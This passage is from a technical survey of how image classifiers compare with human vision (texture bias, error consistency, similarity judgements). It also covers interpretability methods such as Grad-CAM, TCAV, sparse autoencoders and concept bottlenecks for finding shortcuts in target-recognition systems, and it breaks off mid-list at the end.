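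Marin Dujmović, Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers replied in 2020, after reanalysing the data and running further experiments. They found that the agreement was much weaker and more variable than reported, and that it depended on which images and answer choices the volunteers saw. For some types of image there was no agreement. An operator who wanted to know in advance what a weapon would misclassify as a tank would have to predict the computer's answer unaided, which is much harder than picking it from a short list.

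## Whether machines sort and err as people do

Two observers can each get 80 pictures out of 100 right and fail on mostly different ones. They can also give identical answers while using different features, as with the tracks rule and the turret rule. Researchers have therefore compared people and machines by the features they use, the mistakes they make and the things they treat as alike.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

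The best-known experiment on cues, reported in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), set shape against texture. A CNN, or convolutional neural network, was then the usual design for an image classifier, and ImageNet is a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers used a program that repaints one picture with the surface of another, and one of the results had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People still saw a cat, but a standard network called ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9% and split nearly all the rest between a lemur and a black swan.

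The researchers made 1,280 such pictures from 16 everyday categories, including bear, bottle, knife and truck. Volunteers saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Because the networks process a picture in a single pass, the noise made the comparison fairer by limiting further processing in the brain.

Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. AlexNet chose it 42.9% of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. Many other answers matched neither, because many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks.

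The preference for texture came largely from the training pictures. The researchers repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the repainted pictures. This network chose shape over texture 81% of the time. Ordinary ImageNet pictures can often be classified with little information about shape. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels included the right class in its five best guesses for 70% of them. When the researchers trained and tested the same design on repainted pictures, the figure was 10%.

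Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion about texture. They point out that the borrowed textures also carried colour and pieces of outline. The texture filled the whole picture, including the background, which gave it an advantage over the shape. The icons the volunteers clicked on showed silhouettes, which may have biased those who were unsure towards shape.

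They also object that a conflict between cues shows which cue has more influence on a classifier's answer, which may not be the cue it depends on. Suppose a classifier can recognise cats equally well from shape or fur but gives fur slightly more weight. It will classify by fur whenever the two conflict, yet blurring the fur away would barely reduce its accuracy.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. Cutting a picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces destroys the overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up smaller parts such as wheels and ears. A smoothing filter reduces fine texture but mostly keeps the edges. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 pictures from the same 16 categories. This time, the people chose from written names. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on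 the originals.

| Observer | Shuffled, 3 × 3 | Shuffled, 6 × 6 | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 0.949 | 0.647 | 0.925 | 0.969 |
| CLIP | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.984 |

The ResNet-50 with basic training lost far more accuracy from the 6 × 6 shuffle than from smoothing, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relied mainly on local shape. With modern training, the same design kept more than twice as much accuracy after the shuffle. CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, came closest to people overall.

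The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues define texture broadly enough that many bottles side by side count as a "bottle texture", although each bottle has a shape. Both sets of results are consistent with a classifier that recognises small pieces of an object and makes little use of their arrangement. Burgert and colleagues' method has two weaknesses. Shuffling adds straight edges that the original picture did not contain, which may confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. They also chose most of the pictures because a ResNet-50 had classified them with high confidence.

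Their results for overhead pictures matter more for target recognition. Smoothing reduced the performance of networks trained on five collections of high-resolution aerial and satellite pictures much more than that of networks trained on ordinary photographs. Many of the classes in these collections were kinds of land, such as fields and residential areas, that are defined largely by texture. An overhead vehicle detector might behave differently, so its maker would have to test which cues it uses.

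Training goals affect these comparisons too. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) varied the balance between learning to label pictures and learning what pictures look like (generative training). They then compared the networks with people on six tests, including the shape-texture conflict. In all six, the network closest to people was trained on a mixture of the two goals, often near half and half. The network design stayed the same within each test, so the training goal alone made the difference. They also cite work in which blurring the input to an ordinary classifier partly reproduced the shape preference of generative networks, so a more human-like score on the conflict test may have a fairly shallow cause.

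### Failing on the same pictures

Error consistency measures how far two observers fail on the same items, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. For observers *A* and *B* with accuracies $p_A$ and $p_B$, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}} \qquad\qquad p_{\text{exp}} = p_A\,p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B)$$

where $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share that chance would produce.

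Suppose a person and a classifier each get 80 of 100 pictures right. If their errors are unrelated, both should be right on about 64 pictures and both wrong on about 4, so they should agree on about 68. If they agree on 84 instead, then κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, and both are wrong on 12 of the same pictures. A κ of 1 would mean that both got the same 20 pictures wrong.

People's agreement with each other is well below 1. Chang Ortega and colleagues put it at about 0.39 on a widely used set of distorted pictures, so 0.39 is a fairer standard than 1 for a classifier on those pictures.

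When an operator checks every answer a classifier gives, a high κ between the two means the operator will catch fewer of the classifier's mistakes. In the example, both would be wrong on 4 pictures if their errors were unrelated, but on 12 if κ was 0.5. On the other hand, people can foresee human-like errors more easily. An operator who has trouble recognising tanks in fog will expect the machine to have trouble there too. Foreseeing errors matters most when nobody checks the output before the system acts.

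Clear pictures produce too few errors for a good comparison, so researchers distort them with blur, noise or low contrast. But a given amount of blur may be much harder for people than a given amount of noise, and averaging over the two hides the difference. So Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, used human accuracy to put 65 distortion conditions on one scale. Each condition was one strength of one kind of distortion, and four people had classified its pictures into 16 categories.

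The scale starts from a transformed accuracy, $l = \ln\big(a/(1-a)\big)$, where *a* is the share of correct answers. The difficulty score of a condition is then

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_{d} - \bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}}$$

where $\bar{l}_{d}$ and $\bar{l}_{ud}$ are the averages for the distorted and undistorted pictures, and $s_{ud}$ is the standard deviation for the undistorted ones. On undistorted pictures the average was about 2.14, which corresponds to an accuracy of 89%, and the standard deviation was about 0.28. If everybody scored 80% under some distortion, *l* would be 1.39 and Δ would be about −2.7. At 60%, Δ would be about −6.2.

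The conditions fell into four groups, which Xu and colleagues call reference, near, far and extreme. People found the reference pictures about as easy to recognise as the originals. They did no better than guessing on the extreme ones, so the comparison with machines leaves that group out.

People's errors were most alike in the near group, where they tended to fail on the same pictures and often gave the same wrong answer. Xu and colleagues suggest that mild distortion can mislead several observers into choosing the same wrong category. Under stronger distortion, errors varied more from person to person.

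They compared these errors with those of 31 CNNs, vision transformers and vision-language models. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of a picture from the start, whereas a CNN begins with small neighbourhoods. Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from pictures together with text. The researchers measured agreement by averaging error consistency with the rate at which two observers give the same wrong label when both are wrong. They then divided each network's agreement with people by people's agreement with each other, so a score of 1 would mean the human level.

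Vision-language models were the most consistently close to people. In the near group, they and the CNNs scored higher than the vision transformers. In the far group, they and the vision transformers scored about equally high, and both scored higher than the CNNs. (The paper's abstract and results section both report this, but its introduction reverses the result for CNNs and transformers.) Under strong blur or noise, the error consistency between CNNs and people fell almost to zero.

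No network approached the human level overall. Xu and colleagues report that one person's mistake on a distorted picture predicted another person's response better than it predicted any network's.

These rankings do not show what makes a network more human-like. Some of the vision-language models had trained on far more pictures than the CNNs, so their advantage may have little to do with language. Xu and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the difference between families comes from training. Burgert and colleagues' results for CLIP are consistent with this, though that test also covered only 16 everyday categories. Neither experiment included the large general-purpose assistants that now accept pictures. The change in rank is still a warning for buyers, because the network whose errors look most human in light haze may not keep that position in thick smoke.

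### What gets mistaken for what

Error consistency ignores which wrong answer an observer gives. For a weapon, the direction of a mistake can matter more than the number of mistakes. A system that classifies a lorry as a tank may kill the driver, whereas one that classifies a tank as a lorry misses a target.

Human judgements of similarity also have a direction. People say that a robin is more like a bird than a bird is like a robin. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) examines whether the confusions of people and networks are lopsided in similar ways, using about 83,000 human answers to pictures from 16 categories under 12 kinds of distortion.

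An observer can confuse two classes more often in one direction than in the other. If an observer labels 20% of lorry pictures as tanks but only 4% of tank pictures as lorries, the gap for that pair of classes is 0.16. Caglar and colleagues call the share of pairs with any gap the *breadth* of the asymmetry, and the average size of those gaps its *strength*.

Sixteen classes form 120 pairs. On average, people's confusions were lopsided in 71% of the pairs (about 85), with an average gap of 0.042. The networks' confusions were lopsided in fewer pairs, 54% (about 64), but the average gap was more than three times as large, at 0.141.

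The networks' errors were also concentrated in a few classes, and the class that received the most errors varied with the distortion. On a scale where 1 means that the same class always received the most errors, people scored 0.73 and the networks between 0.21 and 0.46. An operator who learns that a system tends to mislabel objects as "bus" in fog may therefore find that it mislabels them as something else in rain.

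Training networks on distorted pictures changed part of this pattern. Two such methods cut the average gap to 0.030 and 0.025, below the human figure, but gaps still appeared in only 50% to 58% of pairs. Combining breadth and strength into one number made these networks look similar to people, although their confusions followed a different pattern.

The difference remained in newer designs. Caglar and colleagues examined 15 more recent systems, including several that score as the most human-like on error consistency. CLIP was among them. When answers were pooled across all strengths of a distortion, the most human-like systems had a breadth of 0.495, compared with 0.923 for people. A system can thus fail on many of the same pictures as people do and still confuse different things.

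Breadth is a less reliable measure than strength. It counts any gap, however small, so collecting more answers tends to raise it, and individual people scored lower than the pooled group. Strength, the average gap, was between 0.024 and 0.043 for every individual observer, while the ordinary CNNs and one group of networks trained on distortions ranged from 0.121 to 0.154.

Caglar and colleagues also suspected that a system's pattern of confusions affects how gradually it loses information as pictures get worse. In the real data, differences in accuracy explained most of that connection. The evidence for a separate effect comes mainly from simulations, where they could hold accuracy constant. They had no matching human data for more than 16 classes, so a detailed list of military vehicles could produce a different pattern.

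### Which things belong together

Researchers can also study how a machine groups things without having it name them. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that fits least well, which implies that the other two are the most alike. Researchers collected about 4.7 million such choices from 12,340 people for a project called THINGS, which covers 1,854 kinds of object.

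A network represents each picture as a list of numbers. Researchers use these lists to calculate the similarity of each of the three possible pairs, and they take the picture left out of the most similar pair as the network's answer for the odd one out. Guessing at random would match a person's choice one time in three.

A team led by Lukas Muttenthaler used this kind of judgement to retrain networks in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2025. The team trained one network, the teacher, to imitate the human choices in THINGS, then fine-tuned other networks to reproduce the teacher's judgements of similarity. The teacher can judge as many pictures as the team needs, whereas collecting that many judgements from people would be too expensive.

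The team tested the networks on a separate set of human judgements at three levels of detail, and fine-tuning improved all of them. The gains were larger for broad distinctions than for fine ones. Even the smaller gains surprised the team, because the THINGS judgements mostly reflect broad differences, so the teacher had never learned fine ones from people.

At one level, the fine-tuned networks scored above 89.21%, the figure for agreement among the people. They could have done so without understanding the pictures better than people did. If four out of five people choose the same picture, the five agree with the majority 80% of the time on average, but a machine that always gives the majority answer agrees 100% of the time. A high score therefore shows that a network predicts the usual answers of a particular group, which may be of little help in sorting munitions if that group has never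 handled them.

### Context and broad distinctions

The usual answer also changes with the situation. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, give the example of pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. The cart can be grouped with the canoe as a vehicle, or with the dog because its picture includes an animal. When the context was a picture of a deer, people chose the canoe as the odd one out, while a network that ignored the deer chose the dog.

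Born and colleagues built a model in which the context changes how much each feature counts. In simplified form, the similarity of pictures *i* and *j* in context *c* is

$$s_{ij\mid c} = \sum_m w_m(c)\,x_{im}\,x_{jm}$$

where $x_{im}$ is the value of picture *i* on feature *m* and $w_m(c)$ is the weight that the context gives to that feature. These weights do much the same job as the attention weights in Nosofsky's model.

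Suppose the dog has the values (1, 0) for "animal" and "vehicle", the canoe has (0, 1) and the horse-drawn cart has (1, 1). With equal weights of 1, the cart is equally similar to the dog and the canoe. If the deer raises the weight of "animal" to 2 and lowers that of "vehicle" to 0.5, the cart's similarity to the dog becomes 2 and to the canoe 0.5, so the canoe is the odd one out. The actual model can also reweight combinations of features that have no simple name, which Born and colleagues note is unlike human attention.

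They tested this on judgements in which people had chosen the two pictures most similar to a central one. Each triplet consisted of the two chosen pictures and one that the person had not chosen, with the central picture as context. The table gives the share of triplets for which each network matched the person. The second column shows networks that Muttenthaler's team had fine-tuned. The last two show the same networks after further training on the new task, without and with context respectively.

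| Network | Original | Fine-tuned on human judgements | Further training, no context | Further training, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT | 38.6% | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Fine-tuning on human judgements helped on this task too, especially for the ViT network, which had started only slightly above chance. But the fine-tuned networks gave each pair of pictures the same similarity in every context. Adding context raised the scores by about another nine percentage points, much more than further training without context did.

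The new data have two weaknesses. Only one person judged each display, so some of the remaining disagreement may reflect that person's taste. The conversion into triplets also assumes that the two chosen pictures resemble each other, although people compared each one only with the central picture. A hammer and a glove, for example, might both go with a picture of a builder without looking alike.

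Human-like groupings can also arise without training on human similarity judgements. Small children learn broad distinctions, such as living versus non-living things, well before they can name particular kinds. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, tested whether training a network on a few such distinctions is enough to produce human-like groupings.

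Researchers used an existing network, usually CLIP, to represent each ImageNet picture as a list of numbers. They found the direction in which these representations varied most and split the pictures in half at the median. Splitting them along two more directions produced eight classes, each of which mixed many kinds of object. They then trained a small network from scratch to predict only these classes.

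Mehta and Bonner ranked every pair of objects in the THINGS collection by how dissimilar a network's representations of them were, then compared that ranking with people's. A network trained on eight broad classes, with labels supplied by CLIP, matched people better than the same design trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It also matched them better than every large pretrained model they tried, including CLIP. Training on the broad classes with about 10,000 pictures, roughly 1% of ImageNet, still gave a better match than training on the 1,000 classes with all of ImageNet.

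Eight classes defined by hand, by combining natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor, worked almost as well. Training on classes based on raw pixel values gave a worse match to brain activity than no training. The benefit therefore depended on which distinctions the classes were based on, as well as on how few classes there were.

But this measure gives heavy weight to separating broad groups. If the objects fell into ten equal groups, about 90% of pairs would contain objects from different groups. A network could then score well by separating animals from vehicles, even if it confused the vehicles with one another. The eight-class network also beat the 1,000-class network within each of ten broad groups, but those scores still compared each object with all the others. Mehta and Bonner accept that recognising particular kinds takes further learning. A target recogniser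 needs that learning because it must tell tanks from bulldozers, and grouping tanks with other vehicles is only a first step.

### Do large models converge on human categories?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that large models trained on different kinds of data are coming to represent similarity in the same way, and suggested that this happens because all the data come from one world. In 2025, Changde Du and colleagues gave the odd-one-out task to language models and to models that also accept pictures, and reported that human-like groupings of objects had emerged. If both are right, bigger and better models might move closer to human categories without anyone aiming for that.

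Jeffrey Bowers, who had helped to reanalyse the experiment with nonsense images, and his colleagues argued against such conclusions in 2023. A network can predict human responses well just because its features happen to correlate with the ones people use. They therefore asked for experiments that change one factor at a time, as psychologists do when they test a theory of vision. Drew Linsley and colleagues argued in 2025 that as networks became more accurate, they had stopped becoming more like human and animal vision, and some had become less like it.

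The experiments above give some support to both sides. Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, note that larger networks and more varied training data usually bring closer agreement with people. But Mehta and Bonner's small network agreed with people better than much larger ones did. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, the vision transformers were often more accurate on clear pictures, but their errors under mild distortion were the least like people's. The 15 newer systems that Caglar and colleagues tested still had fewer but stronger one-way confusions than people.

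Even if the large models converged with each other, they would not necessarily become more like people. Human groupings reflect both the world and what people need to do in it. For example, someone who collects mushrooms to eat has reason to separate two kinds that look nearly identical if one is poisonous.

The odd-one-out task also covers only a small part of what people do with categories. Demircan and colleagues point out that a painter may care about an apple's colour and a hungry person about its being a fruit, while in an unfamiliar task the apple may play an arbitrary role. They therefore trained a model on thousands of small tasks, each based on a concept such as "fabric items" or "small animals". The model had to work out each task from a few examples, and it received no human judgements.

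After this training, the model's representations of pictures predicted people's odd-one-out choices better than the original ones did, for all four networks that Demircan and colleagues tried. They also better predicted people's guesses in an experiment where volunteers had to discover a hidden category, such as kitchen-related objects, by trial and error. In a second experiment, where volunteers had to learn which objects brought a reward, only two of the four networks clearly improved. Another model that practised the same tasks without having to work them out from examples did worse in most comparisons, so the need to keep learning new categories seems to have contributed to the improvement.

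This comes closer to human concept use than a fixed set of similarities does, but a picture of an object usually shows whether it belongs in a kitchen. Barsalou's "things to take from one's home during a fire" would be a harder test, because the things in that category look so different. Targets and threats would be harder still, because a classifier that agreed perfectly with people about which buses look alike could not tell from that which one was carrying ammunition.

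## Finding out which category a classifier has learned

Comparing a classifier's answers with people's can reveal that the two sort things differently, but it does not show which features produced the answers. To find that out, engineers examine the numbers inside the network. For example, they could establish any of three easily confused things about a tank recogniser and turrets.

The network may hold information about turrets, meaning that a simple calculation on its internal numbers can separate pictures with a turret from pictures without one. It may also use that information, so that changing those numbers changes the score for "tank", but a network can hold information that it never uses, such as whether the sun was shining. Finally, the pattern it uses may cover the same things as the word "turret". If the pattern also fits the drums of cement mixers, "turret" is the wrong name for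 it.

### Heat maps

The most familiar method colours the parts of a picture that influenced the classifier's answer. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a version that engineers still use widely. It takes a trained network, one picture and one class, and produces a heat map for that class.

The last convolutional layer of a CNN contains a stack of grids, often 14 by 14 cells each. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern is present in each part of the picture. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for the class would change if each cell increased slightly, and averages this over the grid to get the grid's weight. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero:

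$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} \qquad\qquad L^c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

$y^c$ is the raw score for class *c*, $A_{ij}^k$ is the value in one cell of grid *k*, and *Z* is the number of cells in a grid. Suppose one grid responds to tracks and has a weight of 0.5 for "tank", and another responds to wheels and has a weight of −0.2. A cell with a value of 4 for tracks and 1 for wheels gets 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 and appears bright on the map. A cell with 0 for tracks and 3 for wheels gets −0.6, which becomes zero, so the map does not show that the wheels counted against "tank".

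The map has a firm mathematical basis in networks that average these grids and compute the class scores directly from the averages. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) explains that in these networks, the map's values before the negative ones are set to zero add up to the class score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. In other networks the map is only an approximation.

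When a heat map has 14 by 14 cells on a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels. Even an exact map would show only where the evidence was. A bright patch on a tank's hull could come from its shape, its paint or the mud on it. *BarkNet-Lite* (2026) describes a classifier that identifies trees from their bark. The classifier's heat maps highlighted the trunk instead of the background, and the paper concludes that it had not learned to recognise the places where the photographs were taken. But the light and the camera at each place also affect how the bark looks, so the classifier could still have learned to recognise the places from the trunk.

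A map may also cover the object even though the network relied on the background, according to *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of these methods. One check is to keep only the region that the map marks and see how far the class score falls. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) did this with Grad-CAM, whose maps spread over the whole hand and beyond, and with a variant whose maps fitted closely around the fingers. The score fell by 54% on average with the broad maps and by 97% with the close-fitting ones, so the close-fitting maps had left out much of what the network used.

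Other maps contain hardly any information. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) found that some Grad-CAM maps of silicon wafers were almost entirely dark. Others showed nearly the same blob every time and seemed to follow the type of defect only because the wafer was visible through the colours. *CASE* (2025) reports that many methods of this kind produce almost identical maps for different classes. If the maps for "tank" and "lorry" look the same, neither explains why the network chose "tank".

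### Tests for a named concept

An engineer who suspects that a classifier uses a particular concept can test for it directly. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a method called TCAV, in which the user supplies a few dozen pictures of the concept, such as stripes, and some random pictures. TCAV trains a simple classifier to separate the two groups using the numbers that one layer of the network produces for each picture. The direction in which those numbers change from "random" to "striped" represents the concept.

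The next step measures whether moving a picture's internal numbers slightly in that direction would raise the score for a class:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)+\epsilon\, v_C^l\big)-h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v_C^l$$

Here $f_l(x)$ is the list of numbers that picture *x* produces in layer *l*, $v_C^l$ is the direction for concept *C*, and $h_{l,k}$ turns the layer's numbers into the raw score for class *k*. With just two numbers in the layer, a direction of (0.6, 0.8) and a gradient of (2, −1) give 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards the concept raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of pictures in the class for which this result is positive:

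$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x\in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x)>0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

If "snow" raises the tank score for 170 out of 200 tank pictures, its TCAV score is 0.85. The TCAV score counts only the sign of each effect, so a concept that raises the tank score very slightly in every picture gets a 1. A TCAV score of 0.85 therefore does not mean that snow accounts for 85% of the answer.

If the simple classifier can separate new concept pictures from random ones, the concept is readable from that layer. The derivative separately indicates whether the class score is sensitive to the concept. Kim and colleagues could read colours from every layer of a network but found objects easier to read from the later ones.

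Even a random set of pictures yields a direction, so the researchers repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its score differs reliably from 0.5. A direction that passes this test may still not match the word. When they used pictures of chief executives to define "CEO" and sorted pictures of stripes by closeness to that direction, the top three were pinstripes. The direction had picked up how chief executives often dress rather than their role. A direction built from pictures of "threats" could similarly reflect dark clothing or the angle of a security camera.

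Researchers tested TCAV in an experiment where they could work out how much a classifier relied on captions. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions that were sometimes wrong, then removed the captions to see how much accuracy fell. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people who looked at heat maps from the same networks correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

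### Features found without naming them first

TCAV can only test for a concept that somebody suggests. A sparse autoencoder splits the network's internal activity into features without needing their names in advance. Splitting the activity helps because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. In 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable features in language models.

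The input is a large number of activity lists *h*, one for each picture. The autoencoder is a small extra network that turns each list into a much longer list of features *f* and then tries to reconstruct the original from it:

$$f = \max(0,\, W_e h + b_e) \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

Training adjusts the settings *W* and *b*. The first part of the loss penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises activity in the feature list, so only a few features are active for any one picture. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but usually makes the reconstruction worse. A layer with 1,000 numbers might yield 16,000 features, with about 50 active at a time.

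Somebody still has to decide what each feature means, usually by looking at the pictures that activate it most strongly. If those all show tanks, the natural label is "tank", even though the feature may also respond weakly to bulldozers, which do not appear among the top pictures. Rosch and Mervis saw a similar mistake in their students, who judged a category by its best examples.

The engineer also chooses the number of features, and a longer list may split "tank" into "tank in snow" and "tank from the side". The reconstruction leaves out some of the activity, and a shortcut could lie in the missing part. Finding a snow feature shows that snow can be read from the network's activity. To show that the network uses the feature, the engineer must switch it off and see whether the tank score changes.

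### Networks that must predict attributes first

Instead of searching a finished network for concepts, an engineer can build them in. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks whose final answer depends only on a short list of predicted attributes:

$$\hat c = g(x) \qquad\qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

The first part, *g*, turns an X-ray into attributes such as "bone spurs", and the second part, *f*, turns those attributes into a grade of arthritis. A tank recogniser might predict "tracks", "turret" and "gun barrel" before giving its answer. The user can correct a wrong attribute and see whether the answer changes. In the paper's experiments, such networks made about as many errors on the final task as ordinary ones, but someone has to label every attribute in every training picture.

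The network may still use more than the named concepts. Only the attribute scores reach the final step, but a score can carry more information than its name suggests. Suppose the network gives "turret" a score of 0.97 for a tank in snow and 0.90 for a tank on grass. Both scores mean that a turret is present, but the second part of the network can use the difference to tell snow from grass. Researchers call this leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces the problem to the usual training goal, which requires each internal value to predict its concept but lets the value carry other information too. The paper proposes also requiring the concept to account for the value.

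The training method also affects whether the second part learns to use such small differences. It cannot learn to use them if it trains on the true attributes, marked only as present or absent. If both parts train together, any extra information in the attribute scores that improves the final answer lowers the loss.

The attribute may also cover the wrong things. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) used heat maps to trace attributes back to the pictures and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there. The earlier doubts about heat maps apply to this evidence too, but the problem can arise in principle, because a "turret" attribute trained only on snowy turrets can rely on the snow, just as an ordinary tank recogniser can.

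### Tests with planted shortcuts

Researchers can test whether explanations reveal shortcuts by putting a known shortcut into the training data and seeing who notices it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They marked the pictures of one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

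They then checked that each network had learned the shortcut. A network counted as relying on the tag if adding it to other pictures moved more than 85% of them into the marked class. They also trained normal networks, for which the figure was below 10%. They used four types of heat map, not including Grad-CAM, to explain both kinds of network.

The table shows how closely the maps of tagged pictures resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. A score of 1 means the two are identical, and a score above 0.75 counts as high similarity. Each range covers the four methods.

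| Pictures | Networks that used the tag | Networks that ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Dogs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it fairly strongly when the network did not. For the dogs, the ranges of highlighting strength in the two cases largely overlap. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted might therefore reject a sound network. The maps were even less reliable for the blurred background, which has no clear outline to highlight.

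TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it missed the blur even when they tested for it. It raised fewer false alarms. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, the results for the faulty and normal networks looked alike.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model. For a faulty classifier, the median answer was 4 among people who saw no explanation. It was 3 among people who saw a heat map or TCAV results but hadn't been told about possible shortcuts. Only people who saw the TCAV results and knew about possible shortcuts rejected the classifier, with a median of 2.

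Later work is somewhat more favorable to heat maps. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may help even when the shortcut is unknown. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) planted a marker in the pictures of one class and trained a network whose accuracy was 98% with the marker and 63% without it. In 92% of unmarked pictures, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map still fell where the marker would have been. The tester knew where to look, but someone else would have seen a bright spot with nothing in it, which might at least have made them ask why it was there.

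### Shortcuts in large pre-trained models

Many engineers now start from a large model that someone else trained, so a shortcut in that model can affect every classifier built on it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in several widely used models in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but relied on the questioners' facial expressions (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

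Their main tool explains why a model represents two pictures as similar by dividing the similarity score among pairs of regions, one from each picture. PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, represented X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar largely because of lettering on the images. A COVID-19 classifier built on it scored 88.6% overall, with equal weight for patients with and without the disease. It classified every X-ray from the NIH correctly but wrongly flagged 40% of the X-rays of patients without COVID-19 in a more mixed collection. That is about 10 out of 25 pictures, so the percentage is imprecise, but it fits the pattern in the earlier X-ray studies.

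CLIP also relied on lettering in ordinary photographs. It treated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because the same logo appeared in the corner of both. When Kauffmann and colleagues pasted the logo onto every picture in a test with eight kinds of vehicle, including fire engines and pickups, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP dropped from 85.0% to 80.5%. After they removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to text, the classifier scored 85.0% even with the logo.

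With pictures of fish, the models responded mainly to the people and hardly at all to the fish. The accuracy of every model fell, by up to 7.5 percentage points, when the test used only pictures with people and had balanced classes. The researchers attribute these shortcuts less to the data than to how the models were trained. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and lettering and faces often help with that. Other models learned to match different crops of the same photograph, which they could do from a person in the middle alone.

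This result supports explanations better than the experiment with planted tags does, because the researchers did not plant the lettering or tell the method to look for it. But people can easily recognise lettering as irrelevant, and earlier work had found that classifiers used logos to identify garbage trucks. The coloured maps suggested what to change in the pictures, but the drop in accuracy after pasting in the logo is stronger evidence because it showed that the lettering affected the answers.

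### Describing a classifier's failures in words

Checking heat maps one by one is slow. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tried to automate part of the work at TNO, the Dutch institute for applied scientific research. Their five-step method sorts test pictures into groups and describes each group in a few words, so that engineers can see the conditions in which a classifier fails.

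1. Run the classifier on the test pictures and record which answers are right.
2. Use a vision-language model to turn each picture into a list of numbers. Pictures with similar content get similar lists.
3. Subtract the average list for the picture's class, so that what remains mostly describes the surroundings.
4. Group the pictures whose remaining numbers are close together.
5. Show ten pictures from each group to a second model, GPT-5 mini, and ask it for up to five words on what they have in common.

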